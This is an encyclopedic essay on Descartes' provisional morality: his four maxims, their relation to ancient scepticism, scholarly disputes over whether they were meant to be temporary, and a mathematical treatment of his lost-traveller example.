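# Descartes' provisional morality: rules for acting while beliefs are in doubt

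## The rules Descartes gave himself while he doubted

Provisional morality, in French *morale par provision*, is a short set of rules by which the philosopher and mathematician René Descartes (1596–1650) proposed to live while he examined all his beliefs. He published them in 1637 in the third part of *Discourse on the Method*, which began as a preface to three scientific essays. He was vague about their number, calling them "three or four maxims". They are to follow the law, religion and moderate custom of one's country, to act firmly once one has decided, to change one's desires rather than the world, and to spend one's life cultivating reason. Descartes dates the rules to the winter of 1619–20, when he was 23 and living in Germany. Gianluca Mori, in *Descartes: Story of a Mind* (2025), finds hardly anything about morals in Descartes' writings before 1637, and thinks publication made the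 subject urgent because readers might take a man who threw out his beliefs for an unbeliever.

Descartes used a procedure that philosophers call methodical doubt. He wanted knowledge that nothing could shake, so he set aside every belief he had any reason to doubt. These included what the senses report, because they sometimes deceive us, and proofs, because people make mistakes even in simple geometry. He treated these beliefs as false for the purposes of the inquiry, without concluding that they were all false, until he reached a belief he could not doubt, "I think, therefore I am".

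Suspending judgment does no harm while one is only thinking. But a person who has suspended judgment on whether bread nourishes, or whether the law deserves obedience, must still eat or go hungry, and keep the law or break it. Delaying the choice has consequences too. Descartes compares his provisional morality to temporary lodging. Someone who pulls down a house to rebuild it needs plans, materials and builders, and also "some other house in which we may live commodiously during the operations". He adopted the rules to avoid being irresolute in his actions while reason obliged him to suspend judgment, and to live as happily as he could in the meantime.

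Descartes reports that he first set the maxims apart, together with the truths of faith, and only then felt free to discard his other opinions. So by his own account, he never applied his doubt to the rules he was living by. He then travelled for nine years, more a spectator than an actor in the world's comedies, and rooted out errors as he went.

### The first maxim: law, religion and moderate custom

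Descartes does not support every part of his first maxim in the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *René Descartes* lists three parts: obey the laws and customs of one's country, keep to one's religion, and in all other matters follow the opinions that sensible people in one's community accept. Descartes also warns against making promises.

Descartes gives his own opinions no weight because he means to examine them all, so he thinks he can hardly do better than follow the most judicious people he can find. He concedes that there may be people just as judicious among the Persians or the Chinese, but he follows those he has to live among because that is more useful. To learn what they believe, he looks at what they do rather than what they say. Few people are willing to say exactly what they believe, and many do not know, because believing something and knowing that one believes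 it are different acts of the mind.

When several opinions are equally well regarded, Descartes follows the most moderate. He considers moderate opinions easier to practise and probably the best, since excess is generally bad. He also argues that choosing the middle limits how wrong he can be, even if he has no idea where the truth lies. If the opinions on a question are arranged along a line, someone at the midpoint can be wrong by at most half its length, while someone at one end may find that the right opinion was at the other. This works only when opinions can be arranged that way, and there may be no halfway answer to whether to hide a fugitive or hand him over. Even where opinions do form a line, its middle depends on the range of views one's neighbours happen to hold.

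Kambouchner and Rouquayrol ask in *Descartes' Ethics* how anyone could pick out the most moderate opinions without a great deal of judgment. This is a further difficulty for Descartes, who has just declared his own opinions worthless. Watching what people do makes the task easier, but he must still decide which people are sensible.

Descartes treats religion somewhat differently from the rest of the code. He says that he keeps the faith in which God's grace had him instructed from childhood, and he does not defend this on grounds of convenience. Mori thinks Descartes exempts religion from doubt permanently, but morality only until something better is available. In 1648 Descartes told a young visitor, Frans Burman, that he had written the rules down because people would otherwise accuse him of having no religion and of wanting to destroy it by his method. This is hard to accept as an explanation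 of the whole code, because faith takes up a few words at the start and then almost disappears. Kambouchner and Rouquayrol also doubt that theologians would have found the result satisfying.

The first maxim commits Descartes to following other people's opinions, but its warning about promises keeps him free to abandon those opinions later. He counts as extremes all promises by which one gives up some of one's freedom. He does not object to the laws that allow them, since vows help people of weak resolution persevere in a good plan and contracts make commerce secure. He avoids making them himself because nothing on earth stays the same and he hopes to improve his judgment steadily. If he approved of something today and bound himself to go on treating it as good, he might have to do so after it had ceased to be good, or after he had ceased to think it so. He calls this "a grave sin against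 good sense".

### The second maxim: firmness once decided

Descartes' second maxim was to be as "firm and resolute" in his actions as he could, and to follow even very doubtful opinions, once he had settled on them, as steadily as if they were certain. He illustrates it with travellers lost in a forest, who should not wander about, still less stay where they are. They should walk as straight as they can in one direction and not change it for slight reasons, even if they chose it only by chance. They may not reach their destination, but they will at least arrive somewhere, and will probably (*vraisemblablement* in the French original, the *Discours de la méthode*) be better off there than in the middle of a forest.

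After the story he separates two cases, both of which arise because we often have to act without delay. In the first, we cannot discover which opinion is true, but we can see that one is more probable than the others, and we ought to follow it. In the second, we see no difference in probability, but we ought to choose an opinion anyway and then regard it as true and certain where action is concerned. The travellers are in the second case, since they have no evidence that any direction is better than another.

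Descartes writes that we may treat the chosen opinion as certain "in so far as it relates to practice", because the reason that made us choose it is itself certain. Both the qualification and the reason count against reading him as recommending self-deception. Suppose a lost traveller sets off north. The opinion that the nearest way out lies to the north is doubtful, and an hour of walking doesn't make it less doubtful. But Descartes thinks it is beyond doubt that someone who is lost and cannot tell which way is best should pick a direction and keep to it. The traveller is acting on that rule, and can therefore walk without hesitation while knowing no more about the forest than before.

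Descartes says the principle freed him from the regret and remorse that trouble weak and wavering people, who take up a course one day as good and drop it the next as bad. He calls their condition irresolution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy paraphrases his description of it in his last book, *The Passions of the Soul* (1649), as an anxiety in the face of uncertainty that prevents or delays action.

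These rules were less strange to readers in 1637 than they may seem now. Casuists, the Catholic specialists in cases of conscience, had long argued about how far a person may act on an opinion that is merely probable. The laxest of them accepted any opinion that a recognised authority had published, however weak it was compared with its rivals. Descartes is stricter, as Mori points out, because he requires choosing the most probable opinion and then following it with full constancy. Mori also finds a close precedent in the Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez (1548–1617), who held that a person can be certain of acting virtuously without being certain of the truth. If Mori is right, the most paradoxical sentence in the second maxim has a scholastic precedent.

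### The third maxim: desires rather than the world

Descartes' third maxim concerns what to want, whereas the first two concern what to do. He resolved to "change my desires rather than the order of the world", and to seek mastery over himself rather than over fortune. He argued that only our thoughts are entirely in our power, so when we have done our best about things outside us, whatever we still fail to achieve is absolutely impossible for us. He added that the will desires only what the understanding presents to it as in some way possible. A person who really saw the external goods he lacked as impossible for him would therefore stop longing for them. He would no more regret missing the advantages of his birth than he regrets not owning the kingdoms of China or Mexico. He would not crave health when sick, or freedom when in prison, any more than people now crave wings or bodies as incorruptible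 as diamonds.

Descartes claims that our health and fortune are never *wholly* up to us, since an illness or a court may defeat our best effort. He does not deny that we can affect them, and his phrase "when we have done our best" presupposes that we try. But it does not follow that all such things are *equally* out of reach, as possessing Mexico is for most people, and the consolation he offers depends on treating them as if they were. He seems to know this, since he presents thinking this way as a habit to acquire and admits that it takes long discipline and repeated meditation.

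The habit comes from the Stoics, an ancient school which held that happiness depends on one's own judgments and choices, and that wealth, health and reputation are beyond one's control. Descartes does not name them, but he credits the practice to philosophers of former times who, amid pain and poverty, enjoyed a happiness their gods might have envied. Mori traces this tradition from the Stoic teacher Epictetus to Justus Lipsius, a scholar who helped revive Stoicism around 1600. Mori also notices that Descartes is inconsistent about the ancient moralists. In Part One of the same book he dismisses what they called virtue as often no more than callousness, vanity or despair, but in Part Three he admires them for much the same detachment.

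### The fourth maxim, if it is one

Descartes ends the code by reviewing people's occupations in order to choose the best. He declines to comment on anyone else's, but thinks he can do no better than continue in his own, "devoting my whole life to the culture of my reason" and advancing in the knowledge of truth by his method. This gave him intense satisfaction, and every day he discovered truths that seemed to him important and that other people did not know.

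Descartes leaves open whether his choice of career is a fourth maxim. He refers to "three or four" maxims, though in a letter of 1645 he counts three. He also presents the choice as his own and does not openly recommend it to others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that it is not truly a moral maxim and only restates his commitment to seeking knowledge. Mori counts it as an additional maxim, meant for every reader despite the personal tone, and as the only part of the code that was never provisional.

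This last resolution matters more than the number of rules, because Descartes says that the other three depended on it alone. He explains why for each in turn. Because God has given each of us some light to distinguish truth from error, Descartes could not have been content with other people's opinions for a moment unless he intended to examine them when he was ready. He could not have followed those opinions without scruple if he had thought that doing so would lose him a chance to find better ones. And he could not have limited his desires, or been content, unless he was on a path he trusted to lead to all the knowledge and true goods within his reach. His reasoning rests on the principle that we pursue or avoid things only as our understanding represents them as good or bad, so to act well it is enough to judge well, and whoever judges as well as he can will also do his best.

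Mori reports that the French scholar Jean-Marie Beyssade saw a circle here. This is understandable, since the rules protect the inquiry and the inquiry justifies the rules. The circle does not look vicious, because two things may each exist for the sake of the other. But it does limit the justification, since someone who conforms, holds firm and limits his desires without intending to examine anything lacks the reason Descartes gave for following the rules.

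### The sceptic's problem of action

The problem the maxims address is much older than Descartes. The ancient sceptics named after Pyrrho aimed to suspend judgment, and the fullest surviving account of their views is by Sextus Empiricus, who probably lived in the second or third century CE. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus*, the sceptic is skilled at finding an equal and opposing argument for every argument, which leads to suspension of judgment and eventually to tranquillity. Critics replied that nobody could live this way, an objection scholars call *apraxia*, Greek for "inaction".

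*Apraxia, Appearances, and Beliefs* (Grgić, 2016) sets out an objection to scepticism that Sextus himself reports. Life consists of choosing some things and avoiding others. A sceptic who does neither has given up on life and stays fixed "like some vegetable", but if he does choose, he has given up scepticism. If a tyrant orders him to do something unspeakable, the sceptic either chooses death by refusing or avoids torture by obeying. Either way he prefers one thing to another, which only someone with a belief about good and bad would do.

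Sextus answers that the sceptic lives by appearances, without holding opinions about how things really are. The sceptic also follows everyday practice, which Sextus divides into four parts. Nature equips us to perceive and think. Feelings such as hunger and thirst compel us to eat and drink. We inherit laws and customs, which lead us to accept, for ordinary purposes, that piety is good. Finally, we learn crafts. Under the tyrant, the sceptic will perhaps choose by his ancestral laws and customs, and he will suffer less than other people because he does not also believe that what is happening to him is bad by nature.

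Grgić points to an apparent gap in this answer. When it seems hot to a sceptic, she cannot help assenting to that, but she must also decide to move into the shade, and the appearance alone does not make that decision for her. His solution is that Sextus refuses to describe the sceptic's actions in terms of belief. It is also unclear whether Sextus recommends obedience to laws and customs. Marchand, in *Sextus Empiricus et la politique*, suggests that Sextus's reference to them may simply describe what people do.

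Descartes' first maxim clearly resembles this reply, but he had more recent models than Sextus. Michel de Montaigne (1533–1592), whose *Essays* made ancient skepticism fashionable in France, and his follower Pierre Charron both taught conformity to the customs of one's country. *Descartes's provisional skepticism morality and epistemic bubbles* reconstructs an argument common to Sextus, Montaigne and Charron: people suffer from the fear of judging and choosing wrongly, but this fear is useless because the truth about the world is never evident, and following local custom makes for a peaceful life. Descartes also wants to be free of that fear. Like Montaigne, he writes about morals by reporting what he has found good for himself and leaving the reader to judge.

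Still, Descartes insisted that he was not imitating the sceptics, "who doubt only that they may doubt". He compared his doubting to digging through loose earth and sand to reach rock or clay. His description is unfair to Sextus, for whom doubt led to tranquillity, but the difference in purpose is real. Descartes does not mention a second difference, which is that nothing in Sextus' four elements corresponds to the second maxim. The sceptic goes along with hunger and custom without having to regard any appearance as true, whereas Descartes settles on an opinion and then treats it as certain in practice. The second maxim therefore supplies the step from appearance to action, where Sextus' answer looked weak.

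### The conduct of life and the contemplation of truth

Treating a doubtful opinion as certain seems to conflict with the rule that one should assent only to what is clear. Critics raised a version of this problem in 1641, when Descartes published the *Meditations*, his full treatment of methodical doubt, together with several sets of objections and his replies. The second set came mainly from his friend Marin Mersenne, a friar and mathematician. If the will goes wrong whenever it follows an unclear idea, the objectors argued, then a Turk does not sin by refusing Christianity, whose truth he does not clearly see. Worse, the will may accept almost nothing, because we know almost nothing with the clarity Descartes demands.

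On religion, Descartes replied that the content of faith may be obscure so long as the reason for accepting it is clear. In the second maxim, too, a certain reason supports a doubtful opinion. He said he had carefully distinguished the conduct of life from the contemplation of truth. In contemplation we should withhold assent from whatever we do not perceive clearly enough, but in life we should not always wait even for probability. Sometimes we must choose among many alternatives "knowing nothing about them", in the modernised English of Early Modern Texts. We should then hold to the choice as firmly as if we had made it for the clearest of reasons, so long as no reasons can be brought against it. He referred his critics to the *Discourse* for the explanation. The *Meditations* dealt only with the contemplation of truth, he added, so he could safely carry distrust to extremes there because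 no action was at stake.

Descartes used opposite standards for action and inquiry. In Part Four of the *Discourse*, he says that in conduct one must sometimes follow very uncertain opinions as though they were beyond doubt, but that in the search for truth he rejected as false anything he could doubt in the least. He could apply both standards to the same opinion, relying on his eyes to cross a street and setting aside what they showed him when he sat down to write.

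Descartes recognised moral certainty as a middle grade between complete certainty and mere opinion. The *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it as certainty "sufficient to regulate our behaviour", the kind we have about practical matters that we never doubt, though we know that they could, absolutely speaking, be false. His examples in the *Discourse* are that we have bodies and that there are stars and an earth. The encyclopedia argues that judgments about what to do can be no more certain than this. The chance to act passes before we could reach perfect clarity, and such judgments depend on the senses for the facts and on imagination for the consequences, neither of which Descartes considered clear enough for knowledge.

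A lost traveller who picks a direction by chance is far from even morally certain that it is the best one. He has every reason to doubt it and will probably keep doubting it as he walks, but if Descartes is right, he need not doubt that he should keep walking.

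## Whether the rules were meant to be temporary

Descartes compared his rules to a house rented while one's own is being rebuilt, which suggests that he meant to give them up once he had rebuilt his beliefs. Yet in 1645, four years after the *Meditations*, he wrote to Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia that three of the rules were enough to make anyone content, though he heavily changed the first and left out the fourth. Some commentators think the code was a stopgap, others that it was already his lasting ethics, and others that he built a fuller ethics on it. A few think he published the rules mainly to protect himself.

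### What *par provision* means

Many commentators call the code a *morale provisoire*, a temporary morality, but Descartes wrote *morale par provision*. Fonseca (2017), in *Considerações acerca da morale par provision no Discurso do Método de Descartes*, finds that Descartes never applied the word *provisoire* to his ethics, although it was available to him. Fonseca takes *provision* to mean supplying something in advance, and so reads the code as one Descartes could keep and improve. Fonseca cites a 1907 dictionary for this meaning, which is weak evidence for the French of 1637.

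The house comparison itself offers better evidence. The owner must make *provision* of materials and architects, and here the word plainly means a supply. Gonçalves (2015), in *Moral por provisão ou provisória em René Descartes*, reports that Robert Spaemann emphasized this sense. For Spaemann, it mattered that the lodging was complete and had a roof, whether or not the occupant would later move out.

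Étienne Gilson, who wrote an authoritative commentary on the *Discourse*, read the phrase *par provision* as *en attendant*, "in the meantime". He pointed to the Latin translation, in which Descartes makes himself an ethics *ad tempus*, "for a time". Zdrenka (2016) also quotes this translation in *The Provisional Moral Code (la morale provisoire) or the Permanent Ethical Stopgap*. Descartes read and corrected the translation before it appeared in 1644, which makes it less likely that the translator distorted his meaning. When he used the French phrase again in 1647, he connected it with waiting for something better, describing an imperfect ethics that one can follow *par provision* "while one does not yet know a better one".

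Gabaude's *Unité duelle de la morale cartésienne* (1993) and Mingo Rodríguez's *Convivir sin fundamento* (2024) accept both meanings. Gabaude finds three connected ideas in the seventeenth-century phrase: a reserve or down payment that one can add to, the security it gives, and "in the meantime". The down payment seems the most helpful comparison, because someone who makes one expects to pay more but doesn't expect the first sum back. Descartes could likewise have expected to improve his code without expecting any of its rules to turn out wrong. As Zdrenka observes, rules adopted for the time being may be hypotheses that remain in the finished system. The wording therefore doesn't settle whether Descartes meant the rules to be temporary.

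### Stopgap, lasting ethics or cover

One argument that the rules were temporary is that Descartes needed them because he was about to discard his other opinions, and someone who has recovered well-founded beliefs no longer has to borrow his neighbours'. Charles Adam, an editor of the standard edition of Descartes' works, held that the rules state only what it is preferable to do for now, and that a definitive ethics would rest on scientific truth. In a letter of 1638, Descartes wrote that he used the rules only provisionally and meant to change his opinions as soon as he found better ones. This may be weaker evidence than it seems, because the first two maxims had him follow particular opinions about which customs were sensible or which course was more probable, and he could replace all of those opinions while keeping the maxims.

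Commentators who think the rules were meant to be replaced disagree about whether Descartes ever produced a replacement. Gilson thought he did not, because the final ethics presupposed complete knowledge of the other sciences, which Descartes never had. Descartes also seemed to him never to have been satisfied with his work on morals. Gilson still called the provisional rules a strict necessity, and thought they might have reappeared within the finished ethics. According to Gonçalves, Lívio Teixeira went further and held that the inner logic of Descartes' metaphysics ruled out a definitive ethics.

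García Rodríguez, in *Etapas y desarrollo en la moral de Descartes*, argues that Descartes did finish his ethics, and divides his moral thought into three stages. The provisional morality of 1637 let him go on living while he doubted everything. The "imperfect" ethics of 1645 was for anyone who has to act, because by then he had exempted the conduct of life from doubt. The "most perfect" ethics kept the rules of 1645 and based them on metaphysics and his science of the passions, which explains how emotions arise from the body and how we can govern them. The best evidence for this last stage is a letter of June 1646 to the diplomat Pierre Chanut. Descartes wrote that his physics had helped him to establish certain foundations in ethics, and that he was more satisfied on this point than on many in medicine, where he had spent much more time. The letter is evidence against Gilson's view that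 Descartes was never satisfied with his ethics, though in it Descartes claims only to have established foundations.

The division between the first two stages is less convincing. García Rodríguez admits that Descartes never made it. He bases it on the claim that doubt threatened practical life in the *Discourse* but no longer did in the *Meditations*. But Descartes had already exempted his maxims from doubt in the *Discourse*, and in Part Four he applied different standards to conduct and to inquiry.

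A second group of commentators thinks that Descartes' rules did not need replacing. They start from the summary at the front of the *Discourse*, where he promises some rules of morality "drawn from this method". If the rules come from the method, they should share its authority. Cumming (1955), in *Descartes' Provisional Morality*, reopened the question of what those words mean, on which Gilson had followed Lucien Lévy-Bruhl. García Rodríguez reports that Cumming, and later Cimakasky and Polansky (2012), concluded that Descartes' definitive ethics was already in the *Discourse*. Dinu Garber, in *Moral «provisional» y moral «definitiva» en Descartes*, calls the distinction between a provisional and a definitive morality basically groundless, since he finds no important difference between the *Discourse* and the later works. He also denies that the supposed definitive ethics could have been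 a rigorous science in Descartes' sense. If he is right, there was no more certain ethics to replace the rules.

The phrase "drawn from" may be too weak to support this argument. According to Gonçalves, Geneviève Rodis-Lewis took Descartes to mean that one needs such rules to apply the method rigorously, not that they result from its precepts. Her reading is easier to accept, because nobody could deduce obedience to local custom from a method that forbids accepting anything not evident. García Rodríguez also objects that Descartes cared a great deal about the order in which he established things, so an ethics he adopted before he had a metaphysics could not be the one he meant to derive from it. He quotes a further objection from Noa Naaman-Zauderer, that the code contains neither the metaphysical doctrine of free will nor the theory of virtue that Descartes developed later.

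Kambouchner and Rouquayrol grant that objection but still think the rules are true as far as they go. They say the code leaves out the supreme good, the relations between the virtues, the passions, our duties, free will and merit. But they find no fault in its argument, and they infer from Descartes' later use of the rules that the whole "was already solid". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar view to John Marshall and Lisa Shapiro, who argue that the later ethics grew out of the code but made new advances. Martial Gueroult, quoted by García Rodríguez, thought the perfect ethics ends the provisional one by incorporating it.

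Gabaude takes the idea of development furthest. He holds that every ethics is *par provision* because human knowledge can always grow, and that a perfect ethics is an ideal that guides the work but that no one reaches. Morales Guerrero (2017), in *Descartes: filósofo de la moral*, also finds a single, perfectible ethics. Descartes offered it in 1637 as provisions for a traveller through life, and in 1649 as an ethics of generosity, his name for the self-esteem of someone firmly resolved to use free will well. This reading is so flexible that any change Descartes made can count as an improvement. To make it definite, we need a way to tell improving a rule from dropping it.

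The suspicion that Descartes included the rules to protect himself rests mainly on his remark to Burman that he wrote them to avoid being accused of irreligion. He added that he did not like writing on ethics, and he blamed the schoolmen (the university philosophers and theologians of his day). He had reason to fear them. García Rodríguez recalls that in 1643 Martin Schoock, at the urging of the Utrecht theologian Voetius, used Descartes' scepticism to rank him with the atheist Cesare Vanini. Fonseca reports that Pierre Guenancia also attributed the rules less to a philosophical concern than to a wish to be on good terms with the authorities of church and state.

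But the code contains too little piety to serve that purpose well. Kambouchner and Rouquayrol even think that its independence of mind would have given the Calvinists of Utrecht more grounds to accuse him, had they read Descartes in French. The remark also explains only why he put the rules into the book. He could have published them under pressure and still lived by them. His letters to Elisabeth are a useful check on whether he did, because he was not writing them for the schoolmen.

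### The rules as Descartes gave them to Elisabeth

In the summer of 1645 Descartes and Elisabeth were discussing *The Happy Life*, a treatise by the Roman Stoic Seneca. On 4 August he told her that each person can be content "without expecting anything from elsewhere" by observing three things, which he related to the three rules of morals in the *Discourse*.

| Rule | *Discourse*, 1637 | Letter to Elisabeth, 1645 |
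|---|---|---|
| First | Obey law and custom, keep one's childhood religion, and otherwise follow the most moderate opinions of sensible people | Always use one's mind as well as one can to discover what to do or not do in all circumstances of life |
| Second | Be firm in action, and follow even doubtful opinions, once adopted, as constantly as if they were certain | Be firmly resolved to do whatever reason recommends, without being diverted by passions or appetites |
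| Third | Master oneself rather than fortune, and change one's desires rather than the order of the world | While following reason as far as one can, regard the goods one lacks as outside one's power, and get used to not desiring them |
| Fourth | Spend one's life cultivating reason and seeking truth | Absent |

Descartes treats the two versions of the first rule as related, but they give opposite instructions to anyone whose judgment differs from his neighbours'. Vance Morgan, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia, calls the 1637 version an "unreflective social conformism" at odds with the rest of Descartes' philosophy. Cumming nevertheless held that its essential content survives in the 1645 version. Gabaude offers a possible explanation, that Descartes left out the practical applications and kept the principles beneath them. Following sensible neighbours was perhaps the best use a man could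 make of his mind once he had set aside all his own opinions. Conformity would then be one application of the 1645 rule, suited to a period of doubt, and it would be temporary, as the stopgap reading requires.

Descartes confirmed the change on 15 September, when he told Elisabeth that we must examine in detail the customs of the places where we live, to see how far we should follow them. García Rodríguez infers that reason could now justify disobeying a custom. The inference is sound, but Descartes still assumed that we should follow customs to some extent. In January 1646 he assured Elisabeth that people who openly keep the common laws of society live more happily and securely than those who seek their advantage by other means. The September letter also says that we cannot have certain proofs of everything, and must still take sides and adopt the opinions about custom that seem most probable.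 Descartes was therefore using the second maxim to revise the first, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole code lapsed together.

When Descartes wrote privately to Elisabeth, he dropped the clauses on law, religion and custom, which were the ones most likely to calm a theologian. This makes it more credible that caution shaped the first maxim, though he may simply have no longer needed to rely on other people's judgment. The omissions are not evidence that he was insincere about firmness or the control of desire, since he repeated both to her.

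The second rule changed less in substance but took on a much larger role. Descartes had offered it in 1637 as a remedy for irresolution. In 1645 he treated passion and appetite as the main threat to firmness, and added that virtue consists precisely in this firmness of resolution. He believed nobody had defined virtue this way before, and complained that earlier writers had split it into several kinds according to the objects it concerns. On 18 August he defined the supreme good as "a firm and constant will to do whatever we judge to be best", together with the use of all one's intellect to judge it well. The two parts of this definition match the second and first rules of 4 August almost exactly. He gave the definition again to Queen Christina of Sweden in 1647, and in *The Passions of the Soul* he made the same resolution central to generosity.

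The developmental reading is strongest here. Descartes later made the second maxim half of his definition of virtue, which suggests that it was more than an expedient for a man in doubt. But he had not yet said what virtue was in 1637, so his ethics was probably still incomplete. The later version of the maxim still tolerates error. Descartes told Elisabeth that reason need not be infallible, provided that our conscience testifies that we have never lacked the resolution to do what we judged best.

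The third rule hardly changed, and Kambouchner and Rouquayrol find its substance again in article 145 of *The Passions of the Soul*. This continuity is consistent both with the view that the ethics was complete and with the view that it developed. Those who consider the rules a stopgap can argue, consistently with Gueroult's account, that Descartes kept the third rule but gave it better grounds.

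The missing fourth maxim is harder to interpret. García Rodríguez thinks Descartes left it out because he had separated the conduct of life from the search for truth, and a rule about research no longer belonged among rules for living. Gabaude thinks it is still there in effect, since the three principles of 1645 all specify a single duty to cultivate reason. Descartes may also have left it out simply because he was explaining how "each person" can be content, and most people, including princesses, are not free to make research their occupation. We cannot tell from the letter's omission alone which explanation is right. But the omission is a problem for Mori, who considers the fourth maxim the only part of the code that was never provisional, unless he accepts something like Gabaude's explanation.

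### The imperfect ethics and the tree of philosophy

Descartes returned to the subject in 1647, in a preface to the French edition of his *Principles of Philosophy*. He advised anyone with only ordinary, imperfect knowledge to begin by forming a moral code sufficient to guide their actions, because life allows no delay. He then compared philosophy to a tree with metaphysics as its roots, physics as its trunk, and medicine, mechanics and morals as its main branches. By morals he meant "the highest and most perfect moral system", which requires complete knowledge of the other sciences and is the last degree of wisdom. Just as people gather fruit from the ends of the branches, he wrote, the main benefit of philosophy depends on the parts we can learn only last.

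In the same preface he described the rules in the *Discourse* as the principal rules of an imperfect ethics. This counts against the claim that his ethics was already final in 1637, since ten years later he still expected a better one. It also counts against García Rodríguez's separation of a provisional stage from an imperfect one, because Descartes applied both descriptions to the same rules in the same sentence. García Rodríguez names Octave Hamelin and Michèle Le Doeuff ("Red Ink in the Margins") as representatives of the dominant view, which is that the *morale par provision* and the imperfect ethics are essentially one, and that its last formulation is the letter of 4 August 1645.

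The tree is also Gilson's best evidence. Descartes never completed his medicine or his mechanics, so by his own account he could not have had the ethics that depends on them. García Rodríguez answers that the highest wisdom consists in knowing first causes and true principles, which Descartes believed he had found. But "a complete knowledge of the other sciences" seems to require more than the right principles. Kambouchner and Rouquayrol suggest that ethics grows along with the other parts of the tree rather than after they are complete. This reading fits Descartes' work in the 1640s, when he used his physiology to study the passions, better than it fits his statement that the most useful parts come last.

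Descartes does not explain in the preface how a better ethics would differ from the provisional one. He names no rule that it would abolish, and in the letters to Elisabeth he abandons only deference to custom. A better ethics might contain much the same advice, supported by metaphysics and knowledge of the body.

García Rodríguez argues that the rules of even the most perfect ethics would have only moral certainty, since a person can reason as well as possible and still choose badly among options he knows little about. Metaphysics would help him decide which ethics to prefer. For instance, he could reject that of Zeno, the founder of Stoicism, because it neglects the fact that humans have bodies. But metaphysics would not tell him how each of his choices will turn out. In October 1645 Descartes told Elisabeth that we lack the infinite knowledge we would need to judge perfectly all the goods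 we may have to choose between, and should be content with a modest knowledge of the most necessary things. Someone who had the most perfect ethics would still have to act on doubtful opinions, and would need a rule for doing so.

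## Whether it is rational to act firmly on a doubtful opinion

In the *Discourse*, Descartes gave two arguments for his second maxim. A traveller lost in a forest will probably get out if he keeps to one direction, and a person who keeps to his decisions escapes regret. We can check the first claim with arithmetic. The second depends on an account of hesitation that Descartes did not publish until 1649, in *The Passions of the Soul*.

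### Irresolution and its remedy

Article 170 of that book describes irresolution as a kind of anxious fear that keeps a person balanced between several possible actions, so that he does none of them and has time to choose. Descartes thinks this is useful up to a point, but "extremely bad" when he spends time deliberating that he needs for acting. People can also hesitate without anxiety because two options look equally good, and Descartes doesn't count this as a passion. But some people fear choosing badly so much that they stop to look for alternatives even when they have only one option to accept or reject.

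Descartes says that excessive irresolution comes from wanting too much to do well while having only confused ideas. His remedy is to get used to forming "certain and decisive" judgments about whatever comes up, and to believe that we always do our duty when we do what we judge best, "even though perhaps we judge very poorly".

Brassfield (2013), in *Descartes and the Danger of Irresolution*, explains why Descartes needed that last clause, which seems to excuse almost anything. Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment tonight. She may be very doubtful that her choice will turn out best, but she can be certain that it is the best she can think of with the information and time she has, and that she therefore ought to make it. Her firm judgment is about her duty, and she can hold to it more easily than to a guess about the patient's recovery.

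Brassfield also explains why Descartes treated indecision as a serious moral weakness. According to article 60, an irresolute person may act before he has overcome his irresolution, and then feel remorse. Since he has settled on no judgment, he may act on the passion of the moment. In article 48 Descartes describes someone whose fear of death makes him want to flee, but whose ambition makes flight look worse than death, and who obeys first one passion and then the other. Such a person lacks the firm judgments about good and evil that Descartes calls the will's "proper weapons".

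Descartes sets a low standard for these judgments. In article 49 he allows that they are often false and that some of them began in a passion. They still count as firm if the person keeps following them after the passion has gone. A judgment's firmness therefore depends on its stability, which most people can achieve in part of their lives. Brassfield adds that people can do much of the deliberating beforehand. A soldier who decides before a battle to stay at his post has less to deliberate about once it begins.

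Perhaps the doctor cannot be as certain as Brassfield suggests. She knows what she now thinks best, but to call it the best she can do, she must also judge that she has thought for long enough. Descartes gives her no way to tell, saying only that hesitation is bad when it lasts longer than necessary. Unless there is an obvious deadline, such as when the patient will die by morning, her decision to stop deliberating is also doubtful.

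### The forest in numbers

A traveller at the centre of a round forest with a radius of 5 km will get out after 5 km if he walks straight in any direction. If he instead loses confidence after every kilometre, he sets off again in a random direction. Some of these legs will take him back towards the centre, so we cannot add up their lengths to find his distance from it.

We can, however, add up the average squared distance leg by leg. Let *d* be the traveller's distance from the centre before a leg of 1 km, and θ the angle between his new direction and the direction straight out from the centre. After the leg, his squared distance is *d*² + 1 + 2*d* cos θ. The last term averages zero over all directions, so each leg adds 1 to the average squared distance, whatever happened before.

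When he leaves the forest he is between 5 and 6 km from the centre, because the last leg cannot carry him more than 1 km past the edge. The square of his distance is then between 25 and 36. Each leg adds 1 to the square on average, so he needs an average of 25 to 36 legs. If we count the last leg in full, he walks 25 to 36 km on average, or five to seven times as far as the man who went straight. If he doubts more often and changes direction every 100 metres, the same calculation gives an average of 250 to 260 km.

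This is a strong argument for firmness, but it assumes that the traveller starts at the centre of a round forest, can walk in a straight line, finds every part of the edge equally good, and learns nothing on the way. It also compares him only with someone who turns at random, not with someone who turns for a reason.

In 1956 the mathematician Richard Bellman dropped the first assumption. He asked for the shortest path that is sure to get a hiker out of a forest if he knows its shape and size, but not where he is in it or which way he is facing. In the round forest he should still go straight, which gets him out within 10 km. No shorter path is sure to work, because every point on it would lie less than 5 km from its midpoint. If that midpoint were the centre of the forest, he would walk the whole path without reaching the edge.

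A long strip of forest 1 km wide is different, because a hiker who goes straight may be walking along its length. He does better to walk about 1.15 km, turn through 120 degrees, and walk the same distance again. The two legs are sides of an equilateral triangle 1 km high, which is too wide to fit inside the strip at any angle, so he is sure to get out within about 2.31 km. In 1961 Viktor Zalgaller found the shortest path that guarantees escape, which is about 2.28 km long. Someone who knows he is in such a strip should stick firmly to a plan that includes a turn. Descartes' traveller knows nothing about the shape of his forest, so Descartes could promise him only a probable escape.

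A cliff in the traveller's path is clearly more than a slight reason to change course, though he can walk round it and take up his old direction again. Uncertain signs are harder to judge. Suppose that after 1 km in the round forest he hears what may be a road, 1 km to his left. If he turns and finds it, he saves 3 km. If there is no road, he can resume his old direction and reach the edge after another 3.9 km, so the mistake adds about 0.9 km to his walk. Turning shortens his walk on average if the chance of a road is better than about 23 per cent. He may therefore have good reason to turn even though there is probably no road. Whether a reason is slight depends both on how likely it is to be correct and on what he could gain or lose by acting on it.

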